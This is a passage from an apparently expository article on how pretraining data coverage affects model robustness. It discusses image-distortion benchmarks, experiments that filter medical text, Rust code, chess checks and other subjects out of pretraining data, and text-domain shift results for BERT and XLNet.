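LAION-C tests the opposite case with distortions that are unlikely to occur in web images. Li and colleagues, for instance, replaced parts of a picture with tiny photographs or covered it with stickers. A large model pretrained on web images scored 99.8% on the undistorted pictures and averaged about 57% across the six distortions. Fine-tuning on pictures with the same distortions raised that average by about 30 points, to about 88%, so some of the loss came from unfamiliarity rather than from the distortions destroying information.

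Li and colleagues made the strongest distortions severe enough to reduce either people or a standard model to guessing, so the size of the drop in accuracy partly reflects that choice. They also tested 19 people, and the best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. Models were much less accurate on unfamiliar pictures, but people found them hard too.

### Removing a subject from the pretraining text

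Researchers have also removed whole subjects from pretraining text, usually to study how to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used trained classifiers to find medical text in a collection of educational web pages, then pretrained models with up to 1.8 billion weights on what remained. The most thorough method hid individual medical words and phrases, even in documents about other subjects.

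After further training on multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores on biology and other subjects did not drop noticeably. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. A model trained on unfiltered text could predict medical text as well as the filtered model with 1.8 billion weights, using only about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30, presumably because medical passages remained in other documents.

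Medical exams depend heavily on facts, such as the right dose of a drug, that a model can't work out from general language skill. When a task depends less on facts, other text can make up for more of the missing material. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) reduced text containing the programming language Rust to 3% of its normal share of the pretraining data for a model with 7 billion weights. The model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model that was equally good at predicting other text. Its Rust programs compiled (passed the check needed before they can run) 18% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model.

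The researchers then continued training the filtered model on unfiltered text. It closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the text the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Smaller models trained without any documents identified as being about astronomy, in Rust or in Chinese caught up similarly fast in 11 of 12 cases.

Marosi and Antal also trained chess models only on games in which neither player ever gives check, an attack on the king that the opponent must answer. They then showed the models the first check in new games and had them rank the legal replies. The models gave the top rank to the move the player chose in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. In a related experiment, a model that had replies to check in its input but was never trained to predict them gave about half of its probability to moves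 that ignored the check. The models had learned a lot from other positions about which moves are good, but much less about the rule that applies only in check.

These experiments change what a model can learn or predict, whereas a sentiment classifier is usually applied to familiar facts in a different style. The closest experiment to the question-answering studies is the earlier one by Longpre and colleagues, in which removing books from the Pile reduced accuracy far less than removing renditions from CLIP's training data did. But general web pages remained in the Pile and probably contained similar material, and every model was fine-tuned on question answering before the test.

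### When coverage helps

Some results in text do not fit the idea that pretraining coverage explains robustness. According to Longpre and colleagues, BERT's pretraining text was 76% Wikipedia and 24% books, while XLNet's was 89% web pages, so XLNet's probably included more product reviews. But on the Amazon questions of Miller and colleagues, XLNet's score fell more than BERT Large's on the probit scale, and the score of an XLNet variant fell about as much as BERT Large's. Pretraining on more web text did not make XLNet more robust than its SQuAD score predicted. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has counted the reviews in XLNet's pretraining text.

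BERT also generalized well between short critics' reviews and long reviews by ordinary viewers, although the books and encyclopedia articles it was pretrained on probably included few film reviews. General knowledge of English and some labeled reviews seem to have been enough for a mild shift like this one.

Familiar text does not guarantee correct answers either. Pretraining on millions of tweets does not teach a model whether a particular group of annotators would label a tweet without an opinion "neutral". The sentences in HANS are short and use common words, but BERT classified almost all of the dataset's false entailments as true. Web text contains many typos, but models pretrained on it still lose accuracy when someone adds typos to a test.

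The image results are the best reason to worry about text that the web does not cover. Leaving one image style out of CLIP's pretraining data cut its accuracy on that style by more than half, and any language model could have a similar weakness that goes unnoticed if its test sets all resemble its pretraining text. Tests on documents that never reach the web, such as internal company reports or a hospital's notes, are most likely to reveal it, though a model may do well even on these if its pretraining data included enough similar text.

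When a model's pretraining text is public, researchers can check directly whether it covers a test set. Besides searching for copies of the test items, they could train a classifier to recognize the test domain, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for renditions, and report how much of the pretraining text belongs to it. For a closed model, they can test on private documents, but they should make sure the developer won't train on them. Otherwise the documents may end up in the next model's training data, as Li and Flanigan suspect happened with FOMC.
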